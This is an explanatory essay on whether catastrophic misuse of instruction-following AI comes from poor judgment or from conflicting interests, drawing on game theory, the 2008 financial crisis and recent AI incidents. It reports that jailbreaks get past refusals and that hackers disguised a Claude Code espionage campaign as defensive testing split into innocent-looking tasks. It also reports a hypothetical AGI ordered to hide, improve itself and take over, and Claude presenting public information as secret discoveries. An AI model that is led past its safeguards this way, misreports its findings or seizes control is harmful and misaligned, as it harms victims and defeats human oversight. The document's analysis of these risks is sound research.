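# Does Catastrophic Misuse of Instruction-Following AI Come from Poor Judgment or from Conflicting Interests?

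## What is the question, and why does it matter for AI that does what it is told?

Instruction-following AI reliably does what its user or owner intends, whatever the merits of the order. The person or organization whose instructions it follows is its principal, which might be a customer using a chatbot, a company or a ministry of defence. Much research on AI safety concerns systems that fail to do what their principals want. Even if that problem were solved, a principal could still want something terrible, or pursue a harmless goal in a way that ends terribly. Catastrophic misuse is using an obedient AI in a way that leads to harm on a very large scale, whether the orders are malicious or reckless.

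Suppose someone selling a used car asks an AI model to write the advertisement, and the advertisement doesn't mention that the brakes are failing. If the seller doesn't know about the brakes, an AI that asked about the last service might prevent an accident, because the seller never wanted one. But if the seller knows and wants the full price anyway, better advice would only help make the advertisement more effective.

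Suppose a government orders its AI to disable a rival's missile-warning satellites. Its leaders may wrongly believe that the rival is about to attack, in which case a good analysis of the evidence might stop them. Or they may be right that whoever strikes first will win.

The error explanation is that harmful decisions come mainly from false beliefs or bad reasoning. The interest explanation is that they come mainly from rivalry, divergent goals or gains made at others' expense. The difference matters a good deal for one proposed remedy, judgment-improving AI, which means tools that help people form accurate beliefs and reason well about decisions. Such tools would address the main cause of harm that comes from error, but they may do little about harm that comes from interest, and may help the people who would cause it to plan.

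### Why obedience is not enough

Developers have strong reasons to build obedient systems. In *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target* (2025), the alignment researcher Seth Herd sums up the approach as a developer's honest claim that its first AGI will be safe because it will do what the developer tells it to. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Herd expects developers to choose this approach because it extends the way they already train models and keeps them in control of the result. Herd's earlier post, *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI* (2024), describes a careful version called "do what I mean and check". The main alternative is value alignment, in which the AI pursues what is good for people in general. Someone would first have to specify human values precisely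 enough for a machine to act on them.

When an AI does what it is told, safety depends on whoever gives the orders. Their instructions, Herd writes, "might be foolish, accidentally catastrophic, or deliberately malicious". In *Aligned with Whom?*, Anton Korinek and Avital Balwit distinguish direct alignment, which concerns whether an AI system accomplishes its operator's goals, from social alignment, which concerns its effects on society more broadly. A system can serve its operator perfectly and still harm everyone else, even if nobody intends it. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (2024) gives the example of two self-driving cars, each choosing between two routes for a different passenger. If both passengers want the faster road and both cars obey, the extra traffic slows that road down.

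Developers train current models to refuse harmful requests, so these models are not purely obedient. A refusal can stop a malicious user without changing the user's mind. But some users get past refusals with specially worded prompts, called jailbreaks, and in 2025 Herd saw no noticeable trend towards real resistance to jailbreaks. Refusals also constrain customers far more than owners, because a company or government that controls the model can train the refusals away.

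That leaves the principal's own judgment, which better advice could improve. Herd suggests having an AGI predict the likely outcomes of any major request before acting on it. This would not be foolproof, but the better the AGI predicts, the more it would help. The proposal is attractive because nobody has to give up control or settle whose values the AI should serve. But because the AGI is obedient, a principal who finds its warnings tiresome can switch them off.

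### The error explanation

In *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), written for the research organisation Forethought, Lukas Finnveden claims that most of the risk of an AI takeover comes from "unforced errors". (Epistemics here means how people and institutions form beliefs.) Finnveden argues that the vast majority of powerful people do not want AI to take over, and thinks many of them underestimate the risk. If people held reasonable beliefs about it, Finnveden's own probability of a takeover would more than halve. Finnveden also claims that the vast majority of powerful people do not want human extinction and could probably stop those who do from causing it.

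The halving is a personal estimate, not based on a model or survey. Finnveden also acknowledges a case that fits less well. States in a race might see the gap between winning and losing as being as large as the gap between losing and an AI takeover, and then they could knowingly run the risk. Even then, Finnveden is fairly optimistic that they would find a way to stop if everyone involved put the chance of a takeover at 20% or more.

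AI could help supply the better beliefs by making thorough investigation much easier. In an earlier post, *Project ideas: Epistemics*, Finnveden points out that this would let people gather overwhelming evidence on questions where they now have little. Researchers can also train an AI only on material up to a certain date, ask it to forecast what came next, and score its answers. Good scores would give people some reason to trust its methods on questions that nobody can check yet. The same abilities could also be misused, since AI may become better than any human at persuading people of whatever its controllers like.

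*We're all in this together*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes the error explanation further than Finnveden does. It treats the people who make disaster more likely as confused rather than evil, and the future as depending almost entirely on whether someone works out how to build an aligned superintelligence before anyone builds an unaligned one.

All of this concerns loss of control, an outcome that hardly anyone wants. Reckless misuse is very similar. A company that releases a model without realising that it can guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen does not want an epidemic, and an accurate forecast would probably change its plans. The argument's first premise fails for malicious misuse, because the principal wants the harm. The point about stopping the exceptions still applies, since the developer who sold access, or the government that left a laboratory supplier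 unregulated, may have made an error even if the attacker did not. Finnveden suspects that better understanding could reduce the misuse of new technology, mainly for bioweapons.

Poor judgment explains a catastrophe less well when somebody benefits from it. A general might gain from a coup, and a state from a successful first strike. So even if Finnveden is right that most takeover risk comes from error, it doesn't follow that most misuse risk does.

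### The interest explanation

Herd's scenario in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024) begins after developers have made AGI that follows human orders. Someone could then attempt a "pivotal act", a move that stops anyone else from building AGI. But the realistic methods, such as hacking rival projects to sabotage them, might fail or escalate to nuclear war. If nobody succeeds, more and more people and governments will own an obedient AGI that can redesign itself to become more capable. Sooner or later, one owner will tell it to hide, improve itself and take over, perhaps using underground robot factories. Because the AGI's abilities grow exponentially, whoever starts first will probably win.

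Herd likens this to a prisoner's dilemma with many players and only one round, so that nobody can punish a defector later. A prisoner's dilemma is a situation in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual restraint. With two sides, A's payoff written first and higher numbers for outcomes a side likes better, it looks like this:

| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B attacks |
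|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A attacks | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Attacking gets A 4 instead of 3 if B holds back, and 2 instead of 1 if B attacks. A does better by attacking either way, so A doesn't need to guess what B will do. B reasons the same way, so both attack and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back. Neither has misjudged anything, and each would still attack even if it knew exactly what the other intended.

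In a stag hunt, each side prefers to show restraint if the other does, but not otherwise. The name comes from Jean-Jacques Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all keep to their posts, while any one of them can leave to catch a hare.

| Stag hunt | B holds back | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A attacks | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Here A's choice depends on how much it trusts B. Let *p* be A's estimate of the chance that B will hold back. Holding back is then worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 3*p* to A, and attacking is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*, so holding back is better whenever *p* is above one half. Two sides that both want peace can therefore attack each other because each underestimates the other's good will, and accurate information could prevent this.

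Information about the world can matter as well as information about the rival. Suppose both sides in the prisoner's dilemma learn that attacking a rival who holds back is far more dangerous than they had thought, so it is worth 2 to the attacker instead of 4. Each side now does best by holding back if the other does, so the prisoner's dilemma has become a stag hunt. People can also misread which game they are in, and they seem to think in terms of only a few. In an interview published by Stanford Graduate School of Business (2013), the researcher Nir Halevy discusses a study in which at least 70% of people fitted the conflicts they saw into just four games, including the prisoner's dilemma and "assurance", another name for the stag hunt.

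Herd's own hope depends on a change of this sort. After discussing the post with commenters, Herd added that the danger might become obvious to the first people who talk with a superhuman AGI, who might then declare a global moratorium, share the benefits and use their AGI to enforce the ban. Although Herd's argument is about interests, this hope rests on people's judgment. It may be too optimistic, because in some models of AI races, such as the one in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms race even though reaching AGI has negative expected value.

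One commenter objected to Herd's scenario that if the first attack wins, a responsible owner could use the same abilities to attack first and end the contest. Herd replied that decent people will hesitate to risk mass destruction, so the worst actor tends to move first. But that reply describes a different game, because a ruthless owner who prefers conquest to peace faces no dilemma. Such a person would not be better off under mutual restraint, so there is no use in arguing to them that everyone would be.

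The scenario is hypothetical, since nobody has yet deployed the technology in this way, and Herd grants that there are good arguments that it isn't inevitable. The scenario requires attack to be easier than defence and preparations to be easy to hide. Nuclear weapons created a partly similar standoff, which the world has survived so far, but with only nine nuclear powers.

Roger Dearnaley, an AI engineer, argued more generally in a reply to Herd's 2025 post that instruction-following "doesn't help with coordination and conflict problems between human principals". Dearnaley proposed changing the AI rather than informing the principal. The AI would weigh how its user's requests would affect other people, which requires it to understand human values and apply them well, and it could report worrying requests to the company that hosts it. Herd liked the reporting but expected developers to keep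 obedience as the top priority because they fear losing the ability to correct their systems. If they do, rivals will need other help in resolving their conflicts, such as AI tools for negotiation and verification.

### Conflict theory and mistake theory

People had the same argument about politics before they had it about AI. Scott Alexander's *Conflict Vs. Mistake* (2018) develops a distinction that a commenter on his blog had drawn between mistake theorists and conflict theorists. Mistake theorists treat politics as medicine, in which the state is ill, the doctors disagree about the diagnosis, and evidence and debate should bring them together. Conflict theorists treat politics as war between groups with different interests, in which debate has a minor clarifying role at best. Mistake theorists think that more intelligence could save the world, while conflict theorists reply that the powerful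 will never allow the right policy, however many clever people recommend it.

Mistake theory and conflict theory each have an easy and a hard version. In the easy versions, problems come from stupid people making simple mistakes (mistake theory) or from villains (conflict theory). In the hard versions, they come from questions that really are difficult or from clashes between worldviews that outsiders can understand. The hard versions seem to be the better guide to AI, because experts disagree widely about the danger and rival governments have understandable reasons for wanting to be ahead.

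Alexander leaned tentatively towards mistake theory in 2018, and Richard Ngo soon disagreed in *In defence of conflict theory* (2018). In *Why I Am Not A Conflict Theorist* (2025), Alexander gives the example of someone who earns $1 million a year and would save $50,000 from a tax cut. If a million other rich people are already campaigning for it, one more makes almost no difference, so a purely selfish person wouldn't bother to join them. Alexander adds that people often ignore their material interests. A 2017 cap on an American tax deduction cost well-off people in high-tax states about 5% of their salary, by Alexander's estimate, and caused little stir, while vaccines cause uproar even though no parent gains by being wrong about them. Alexander concludes that people mostly hold political positions that make them feel good about themselves, and that they reach them through motivated reasoning,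 which is reasoning steered, often unknowingly, towards a conclusion the reasoner wants. Strong evidence can still change their minds. Alexander does not claim that simple mistake theory is right.

This defence gives only limited support to the error explanation of AI misuse. The beach argument works because one campaigner changes nothing, and Alexander makes an exception for people powerful enough to tip the balance alone, with Elon Musk as a possible example. A head of government with an obedient AGI fits this exception, since a single order may decide the outcome and whoever gives it can expect to benefit. Alexander's argument also addresses only *material* interests. The motives he proposes instead include a wish to defeat and humiliate one's enemies, and a leader with that wish need not be mistaken about anything.

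The two theories also call for opposite responses. *Conflict vs mistake*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong, explains the difference using games. Punishing people who defect on purpose encourages cooperation, because they respond to incentives, but punishing people who defect by accident is pointless and may start a feud. Nisan (2020), in *Conflict vs. mistake in non-zero-sum games*, gives a reason to doubt the parties' own accounts of whether a defection was deliberate. Such games involve both a surplus, meaning how close the players come to the best they could jointly achieve, and an allocation, meaning whom the outcome favours. Whether someone behaves like a mistake theorist or a conflict theorist may depend more on their negotiating position than on their worldview. A side that benefits from the current allocation has an incentive to talk about the surplus and to call the quarrel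 a misunderstanding.

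## How can one tell an error from a conflict of interests?

A leader who starts a war for plunder and one who starts a war by misreading a rival may both say afterwards that they had no choice, so it helps to have a test that doesn't depend on what they say. The full-information test is to ask whether an actor with the same goals, but accurate beliefs and sound reasoning, would still have done the same. If not, the act depended on an error; otherwise, better information would not have prevented it.

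### Applying the test

The first step is to pick a particular decision and whoever made it. One can sensibly ask whether an executive with better information would still have approved a particular purchase of risky loans in 2005, but it is hard to say whether "the banks" would have behaved differently.

The actor's goals then stay fixed, however bad they are. Goals here are the things the actor wants for their own sake. A government that wants to disable a rival's satellites usually wants this for its own safety, so new evidence may change its plan without changing its wish to be safe. If we also improved the goals, by assuming that a dictator who understood everything would care about the public, every atrocity would count as a mistake. For a dictator who cares only about staying in power, the question is what a well-informed person with the same goal would do.

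The next step is to replace the beliefs and the reasoning. For judging AI tools, the better standard is what a careful reasoner could have concluded from the evidence obtainable at the time. By that standard, a surgeon who recommends an operation that 99% of patients survive has made no error if the patient dies. A standard of perfect knowledge would be too strict, because it would count all bad luck as error.

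The last step is to ask whether the act would still have happened if the leader had been better informed. The answer is always partly a guess, since nobody can rerun history.

### Four cases

Suppose a water company tells its AI to switch a city to a cheaper disinfectant, which dissolves lead from the old pipes and poisons thousands of people. The managers drink the same water, and the saving is tiny compared with the compensation they will have to pay. The order was clearly an error, because they would never have given it if they had known about the pipes.

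A government that disables its rival's missile-warning satellites because it wrongly expects an attack has made a mistake about the rival. If the rival really is preparing to attack, but only because it has misjudged the government, correcting the government's beliefs alone would change nothing, since it would still expect an attack. Both sides' beliefs would need correcting. Even that might not be enough in a stag hunt, since two governments could know that they both want peace and still attack, each fearing that the other is about to.

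A chemical company that has its AI find the cheapest way to dispose of toxic waste may choose to dump it in a river that supplies a town downstream. The owners live elsewhere and know what the waste will do. Economists call this an externality, meaning harm that falls on people other than the decision-maker. More accurate beliefs would leave the decision unchanged or help the company dump when nobody is testing the water. If the owners had underestimated the fines, correcting that error might stop them, but only because someone else penalizes the dumping.

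Sometimes the actors are caught in a trap such as the prisoner's dilemma. For example, ten fishing companies might share a stretch of sea, each deciding whether to send out one more boat. Each extra boat earns its owner $10 million, but it depletes the stock and costs all ten companies, including the owner, $3 million each. A company is therefore $7 million better off if it sends the boat, whatever the others do. If all ten send one, each earns $10 million and loses $30 million. The companies would still send the boats even if every manager knew these figures.

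The full-information test gives the same answer for the chemical company and the fishing companies, but the remedies differ. All ten fishing companies would gladly sign an enforceable limit on boats. The chemical company has no reason to sign anything unless the town can pay it or punish it. So when an act passes the test, it also helps to ask whether everyone involved would prefer a binding agreement.

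### Why "what share is due to error?" has no single answer

Many disasters require both an error and a conflict of interests. A state may invade its neighbour because it wants the neighbour's land and overestimates its chances of winning. The full-information test would attribute this invasion to error, since a better-informed state would not have invaded. A similar test that kept the state's beliefs but removed the conflicting interests would attribute it to conflict, since a state that didn't want the land would not have invaded either.

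Epidemiologists have the same problem with diseases. In 1976 Kenneth Rothman proposed a model in which a disease results from a set of component causes that are sufficient only in combination. One disease may have several such sets, and removing any component of a set stops that set from causing the disease. *Educational note* (Pearce and Vandenbroucke, 2020) quotes Rothman's definition, under which a cause may start the chain of events or only permit it. *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Rothman and Greenland, 2005) gives the example of a light switch, which people think of as the cause of the light, although the light also needs power, sound wiring and a working bulb.

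In a hypothetical group of 100 disasters, error alone causes 30, a conflict of interests alone causes 20, and the other 50 require both.

| What the disaster needs | Disasters | Removing error prevents | Removing conflict prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error only | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Conflict only | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Both | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Total | 100 | 80 | 70 |

Advocates of better information can truthfully say that it would prevent 80% of the disasters, and advocates of treaties that ending the conflicts would prevent 70%. The figures add up to 150% because 50 of the 100 disasters are counted in both. Dividing those 50 equally would attribute 55% of the disasters to error and 45% to conflict, but the equal split is only a convention, and neither figure would predict what any policy achieves. The order of the policies also matters, because if treaties have already ended all the conflicts,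 removing error prevents only 30 more disasters.

In a hypothetical example from Rothman and Greenland, the yearly rate of head and neck cancer per 100,000 people is 12 among those who both smoke and drink, 3 among those who only drink, and 4 among those who only smoke. If the differences are causal, smoking accounts for 9 of the 12 cases (75%) among people who do both, and drinking accounts for 8 (67%). Rothman and Greenland add that the sum of such shares has no upper limit, because each case can have many causes. Scientists once rejected an estimate that 40% of cancer came from exposures at work, on the grounds that smoking, diet and alcohol left too little room for it. Their reasoning was fallacious, whether or not the estimate was right. Someone who argued that misjudgement can explain only a few wars because rivalry explains most of them would commit the same fallacy.

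The apparent cause also depends on which factor varies among the cases compared. Rothman and Greenland describe a trait called yellow shanks, which appears in certain strains of fowl when they eat yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several strains will think the trait is genetic, because only one strain develops it. A farmer who keeps only that strain, and feeds some birds white corn, will blame the diet. Similarly, two historians could study the same kind of war and notice different causes. One who compares well-informed rivals with badly informed ones will notice the effect of error, while one who compares badly informed rivals with badly informed friends will notice the effect of rivalry.

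Even perfect figures on how often disasters happen might not show how many need both causes. *On causal and preventive interdependence* (Pearce and Greenland, 2023) gives a hypothetical example with two people and two hazards. One person falls ill from either hazard, and the other only from both together. Each hazard alone makes one person ill, and the two together make both ill. The totals would be the same if each hazard harmed a different person. Such figures can show how many cases removing a hazard would prevent, which is usually what a policymaker wants to know, but they can't always show why.

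### Did bankers see the 2008 crash coming?

Before the financial crisis of 2008, American banks bundled home loans together and sold investors claims on the repayments, a practice called securitization. House prices roughly doubled between 2000 and 2006 and then fell by more than 30%, borrowers defaulted, and the investment banks Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers collapsed. In *Paid to Fail* (2010), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, Lucian Bebchuk and two colleagues asked whether to blame "hubris and errors in judgment" or "flawed incentives" at these two firms.

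It is difficult to tell what bankers believed from what they did at work, because they had good reasons to keep selling whether or not they expected a crash. Internal documents can help, as they do with companies that hide hazards. *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014) instead examined what bankers did with their own homes. Someone who privately expects house prices to crash has a strong reason to protect their own money, and no employer pays them to do otherwise.

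Cheng and colleagues took 400 people from the registration list for the securitization industry's largest conference in early 2006. Most were mid-level managers, such as traders and vice presidents, whose job was to understand what the loans were worth. One comparison group was 400 analysts who covered large companies other than homebuilders, had similar careers, and also earned more during the boom. The other was 400 lawyers who did not specialise in property, matched to the securitization managers by age and location. Public records showed which homes each person had bought and sold from 2000 to 2010.

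If the managers knew what was coming, they should have sold homes or moved to cheaper ones in 2004–2006, or at least avoided buying more. They showed little sign of selling or downsizing, and in each of those years they sold slightly less often than the analysts. In 2005, they bought a second home or traded up about 12 times per 100 homeowners, compared with 7 for the analysts and 8 for the lawyers. After adjustment for age and owning several homes, only the gap with the analysts was statistically significant. That gap was wider in Southern California, where the boom and the crash were larger, than around New York.

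Cheng and colleagues also compared each person's returns with what they would have earned by keeping the homes they had in 2000. Trading left all three groups worse off, and the managers did about 2.7 percentage points worse than the analysts. Managers who sold securitized loans did worse than those who bought them. One would expect the opposite if the sellers had known the market was unsound. The managers also did not buy more cautiously relative to their incomes, although the income data are poor.

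This is strong evidence that the typical manager did not foresee a general crash. It is weaker evidence about whether managers expected the riskiest loans to fail, since they were not that kind of borrower themselves. Some may also have hedged by betting against housing shares, which the records would not show. Perhaps nobody could have identified the bubble from the evidence available, in which case the managers were unlucky rather than mistaken. However, a preliminary 2012 draft by Cheng and colleagues reports that property lawyers did better with their own homes than the managers did, which suggests that the bubble could have been identified. This comparison is not in the main text of the published article, so it deserves less weight.

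A larger gap between this finding and the full-information test is that the study shows the managers held a false belief, but not that they would have behaved differently at work without it. A manager who learned in 2005 that prices would crash might have sold the holiday home and kept selling securitized loans until the bonus arrived. Cheng and colleagues think that beliefs and incentives probably reinforced each other. A lender with little reason to check borrowers will check them even less if it expects house prices never to fall. The incentives may also have helped produce the beliefs, which the housing records can't rule out.

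### What the chief executives lost

Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2010), in *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*, studied the chief executives of 98 large American banks and similar firms. At the end of 2006, the median chief executive held shares and options in the bank worth about $36 million, roughly eight times a year's pay. More than three-quarters reported no sales of shares over the next two years, and trading disclosures showed none of the common hedges against a fall in the share price. On average they lost $31.5 million on their shares, though the median loss was $5.1 million. Banks whose chief executives had more money at stake did worse in the crisis. Fahlenbrach and Stulz conclude that these executives took risks they thought would pay off for shareholders and for themselves.

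Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann (2010), in *The Wages of Failure*, reply to an earlier draft of that paper by adding up what executives had already received. The chief executives of Bear Stearns and Lehman each lost more than $900 million on paper, measured from the share price's peak. But between 2000 and 2008 the top five executives at Bear Stearns received about $1.4 billion from bonuses and share sales, and those at Lehman about $1 billion. Their holdings at the start of 2000 had been worth about $800 million and $600 million, so both teams received much more than their initial holdings were worth, while long-term shareholders lost most of their money. The executives did not have to return bonuses when the profits used to justify them disappeared.

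Bebchuk and colleagues accept that the executives did not foresee the collapse, since they would otherwise have sold all the shares they could. For them, the issue is whether the executives had reason to accept too high a *chance* of collapse at some unknown date. Suppose a risky strategy earns an executive an extra $20 million a year, with a 10% chance each year of a collapse that would cost the executive $100 million. The expected loss is $10 million a year, so the executive gains on average, even if a collapse would cost other people billions. An executive who knew these odds exactly could choose the strategy, keep many shares and still be horrified when the firm failed.

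So large losses do not prove that better judgment would have prevented the risk-taking. But Bebchuk and colleagues studied only two firms, and they say they have not shown that the incentives affected anyone's decisions. Fahlenbrach and Stulz used a broader sample, but they mainly tested whether executives' interests matched those of shareholders. Shareholders can also gain from risks that lenders, deposit insurers or taxpayers pay for, so an executive who served shareholders perfectly might still have deliberately harmed those groups.

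Together, the studies make it likely that most of the people involved were wrong about the crash. They do not show how many would have stopped if they had been right, so they cannot establish how much a better forecasting tool could have achieved.

### Estimating what informed people would want

Political scientists have tried to answer the counterfactual question for voters. Larry Bartels's *Uninformed Votes* (1996) used surveys from the six American presidential elections between 1972 and 1992. The surveys recorded how people voted, how much they seemed to know about politics, and characteristics such as age, income and education. Bartels estimated how those characteristics related to voting among well-informed and badly informed people, then predicted how each person would have voted with the same characteristics but the highest level of information. If well-informed young renters mostly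 supported one candidate and badly informed young renters were evenly split, the method would shift its predictions for the badly informed ones towards that candidate.

On average, the probability that a person would vote for a given candidate differed from the informed estimate by about 10 percentage points. Many of these differences cancelled out across the electorate, but incumbent presidents still did almost 5 points better than they would have with fully informed voters. Scott Althaus applied a similar method to policy opinions in *Information Effects in Collective Preferences* (1998) and found that the majority would have changed sides on some questions.

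The method resembles the full-information test, with personal characteristics standing in for goals. Its main weakness is that no survey fully records how people who know a lot about politics differ from people who don't. Two renters of the same age and income may want different things, and one may follow the news because of what she wants. If so, telling the other renter everything she knows would not make him vote as she does, and the estimate would wrongly count a difference in values as an effect of ignorance.

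An experiment can avoid this problem by giving information to randomly chosen people. For *Political Ignorance and Collective Policy Preferences* (2001), Martin Gilens told some survey respondents that crime had been falling, or that foreign aid took up a very small part of the American budget. Those who heard about crime were less keen on spending more on prisons, and those who heard about aid were less keen on cutting it. Gilens also found that people with good general knowledge of politics often lacked the specific facts that would change their minds, so an estimate based on general knowledge can understate the effect of ignorance as well as exaggerate it. Such experiments need many people facing the same choice, so they are hard to use for decisions that very few people face, such as a head of government deciding whether to start a war.

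## What do harms involving AI so far suggest?

Nobody has yet used an obedient AI to cause a catastrophe, but people have directed or relied on AI systems in ways that caused smaller harms. Some of these cases are documented well enough that we can apply the full-information test to them.

### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. Airwars (2026), an organisation that records civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger. A UN fact-finding mission gave the same figures and attributed the strike to the United States.

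The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. It had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall went up between 2013 and 2016, according to Air Force Times. American target records still listed the building as a military facility. An analyst noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a tool not linked to the target database, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation recounted in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Officials reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the database. The analyst's warning apparently never reached the commanders, though some press accounts speak of ignored warnings.

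Other evidence was easy to find, since the school had its own website. Commercial satellite images from 2018 showed brightly painted walls and a football pitch, according to *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news article that relays American reporting on the Pentagon's investigation.

The AI in question is Palantir's Maven Smart System. It combines radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications into a single picture of the battlefield and proposes ways to carry out strikes, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Bloomberg's sources, cited in EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), said that the school was among the sites Maven recommended for the first day. They also said that some staff at Central Command, which ran the campaign, trusted Maven's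 recommendations too much. Some had expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, 凤凰网 reports. But a Palantir spokesperson said that the company is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence.

If these accounts are right, hitting the school was an error. A commander who wanted to destroy Iran's navy gained nothing by killing schoolchildren, and with a recent photograph, planners would probably have taken the building off the target list. A fairly simple tool might have been enough to prevent the strike. Some targeting experts want software to check each target against public services such as Google Maps and send anything odd to a person for review.

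The answer is less clear for the decisions that made the error likely. ProPublica found that the Pentagon had cut Central Command's team for reducing civilian harm from ten people to one before the war, and refilled only a handful of the posts for the Iran campaign. Bloomberg's sources said that no such specialist had assessed the school. Maven also cut the time spent on target lists from hours to minutes. Elke Schwarz of Queen Mary University of London, quoted by MyJoyOnline, warned that an emphasis on speed leaves very little time to check for civilians. Whoever removed these safeguards may not have realised how many people would die as a result, or may have known roughly and accepted the deaths for the sake of a faster campaign. In the second case, under the full-information test, the strike would count as an error and the cuts as the result of conflicting interests. Nothing published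 so far shows which case is true.

The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was the war crime of attacking a civilian object. This doesn't necessarily mean that anyone knew the building was a school, since an international tribunal has held that recklessness can be enough to make an attack on civilians a war crime.

It is also unclear how much difference the AI made. The outdated record could have misled human planners just as easily, and Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that its sources blame people. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) points to earlier American strikes in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people at a medical facility in 2015 and ten civilians in 2021, when the target was misidentified. Accounts also differ on the role of Claude, Anthropic's language model,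 which is built into Maven. The Decoder reported that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, whereas The New York Times (2026) reported that it does not directly create targets but helps to identify points of interest. It is also not known whether anyone did an optional check of the intelligence's accuracy before the strike.

The Pentagon's own findings might clear up some of this. Members of Congress cited by Egypt Independent say the officer leading the inquiry submitted a first version in April and Central Command held on to it. In October Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to delay publication until after the November midterm elections, and as of 23 October the Pentagon had announced no release date, according to EconoTimes. So most of what is known comes from anonymous officials, who may have their own reasons for blaming a database, software or a colleague.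 If Bloomberg is right about the delay, officials are withholding the findings out of self-interest, even though the strike itself resulted from error.

### Espionage, extortion and fake listeners

*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, published by Anthropic in November 2025, describes hackers who used Claude Code, a version of Claude that can run software by itself, to try to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. They succeeded in a small number of cases. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work, while people chose the targets and stepped in at perhaps four to six important points, for example to approve the move from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them.

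Anthropic attributed the campaign with high confidence to a group sponsored by the Chinese state, but it published few technical details that outsiders could use to check this. Whoever the hackers were, the care they took to disguise their requests shows that they knew what they were asking for. They told Claude that it was working for a cybersecurity firm on defensive tests, and they divided the attack into small tasks that looked innocent on their own.

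Better information would therefore have changed little, except to make the spying more efficient. Claude sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the hackers had to check its results. Better judgment could have prevented harm here only if Claude had exercised it, since a model that recognized the story about defensive testing as false could have refused.

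Criminals have used AI for analysis as well as for labour. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* of August 2025 describes someone who used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals and emergency services, and threatened to publish it. Claude analysed the victims' finances to work out how much to demand, and some of the demands exceeded $500,000. The same kind of analysis would count as judgment-improving AI if a charity used it to plan its fundraising.

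Fraud on music streaming services is less alarming but common. Services usually divide their revenue according to how often each track is played, so someone who programs bots to play their own tracks takes money from other musicians. AI can generate as many tracks as the fraudster needs. The French streaming service Deezer (2026) says in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* that it receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day. Such tracks make up only 1–3% of streams, but up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent in 2025.

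Court documents sometimes show what such uploaders were thinking, which Deezer's figures cannot. In 2024 American prosecutors charged a musician in North Carolina with collecting more than $10 million in this way. According to the indictment, he calculated that 1,040 bot accounts, each playing about 636 songs a day, would produce 661,440 streams a day. At half a cent each, that is about $3,307 a day, or $1.2 million a year. He also wrote to accomplices that they needed a huge number of songs quickly to get around the services' rules against fraud. He understood the scheme very well, so better forecasting would have helped him only by predicting his arrest.

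But better judgment can reduce fraud by protecting potential victims. In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025), OpenAI estimated that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as others use it to commit them. OpenAI has an interest in the answer, and its estimate counts uses rather than money lost or saved. Still, when a harm depends on fooling someone, a tool may prevent it without changing the mind of the person who wants to do it.

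### How datasets record intent

A handful of cases can't show how common each cause is. The best-known source of counts is the AI Risk Repository at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). For its first version, Peter Slattery and colleagues (2024) collected 777 risks from 43 published classifications of AI risk. They coded 35% as intentional, 37% as unintentional and 27% as unclear.

The repository counts descriptions of risks, so its roughly even percentages for interest and error measure what people who write about AI risk have chosen to discuss. If ten documents warn about disinformation and one warns about accidental nuclear war, disinformation gets ten entries and nuclear war gets one, however likely or harmful either may be.

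The coding also draws a different distinction from the full-information test. Slattery and colleagues call a risk intentional if it results from an *expected* outcome of pursuing a goal, and unintentional if the outcome is unexpected. By this definition, a company that knowingly dumps toxic waste in a river to save money would cause intentional harm, as would a terrorist who poisons the same river on purpose. The repository also attributes 51% of its risks to AI systems and only 34% to people, so some of its intentional risks concern an AI that pursues harmful goals of its own.

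Incident databases record real events, but they depend on what journalists report and how a person or program summarises it. The incident monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) uses AI to write its summaries. Its entry *AI-Assisted Targeting by Project Maven Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran* (2026) states as fact that Maven's recommendations contributed to the mistaken attack on a school in Minab. A second entry, *US Military Uses Palantir AI System in Iran War* (2026), includes the same attack, so adding up the entries would count one strike twice. The AI Incident Database's *Palantir* page more cautiously describes a "purportedly" AI-enabled system that was "reportedly" implicated.

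AI companies have better evidence of intent, because they can read what users asked for. By October 2025 OpenAI had reported disrupting more than 40 networks that broke its rules since February 2024, including scammers and covert propaganda campaigns. But the investigators were looking for abuse, so their reports contain almost no honest mistakes and can't be used to estimate how common those are.

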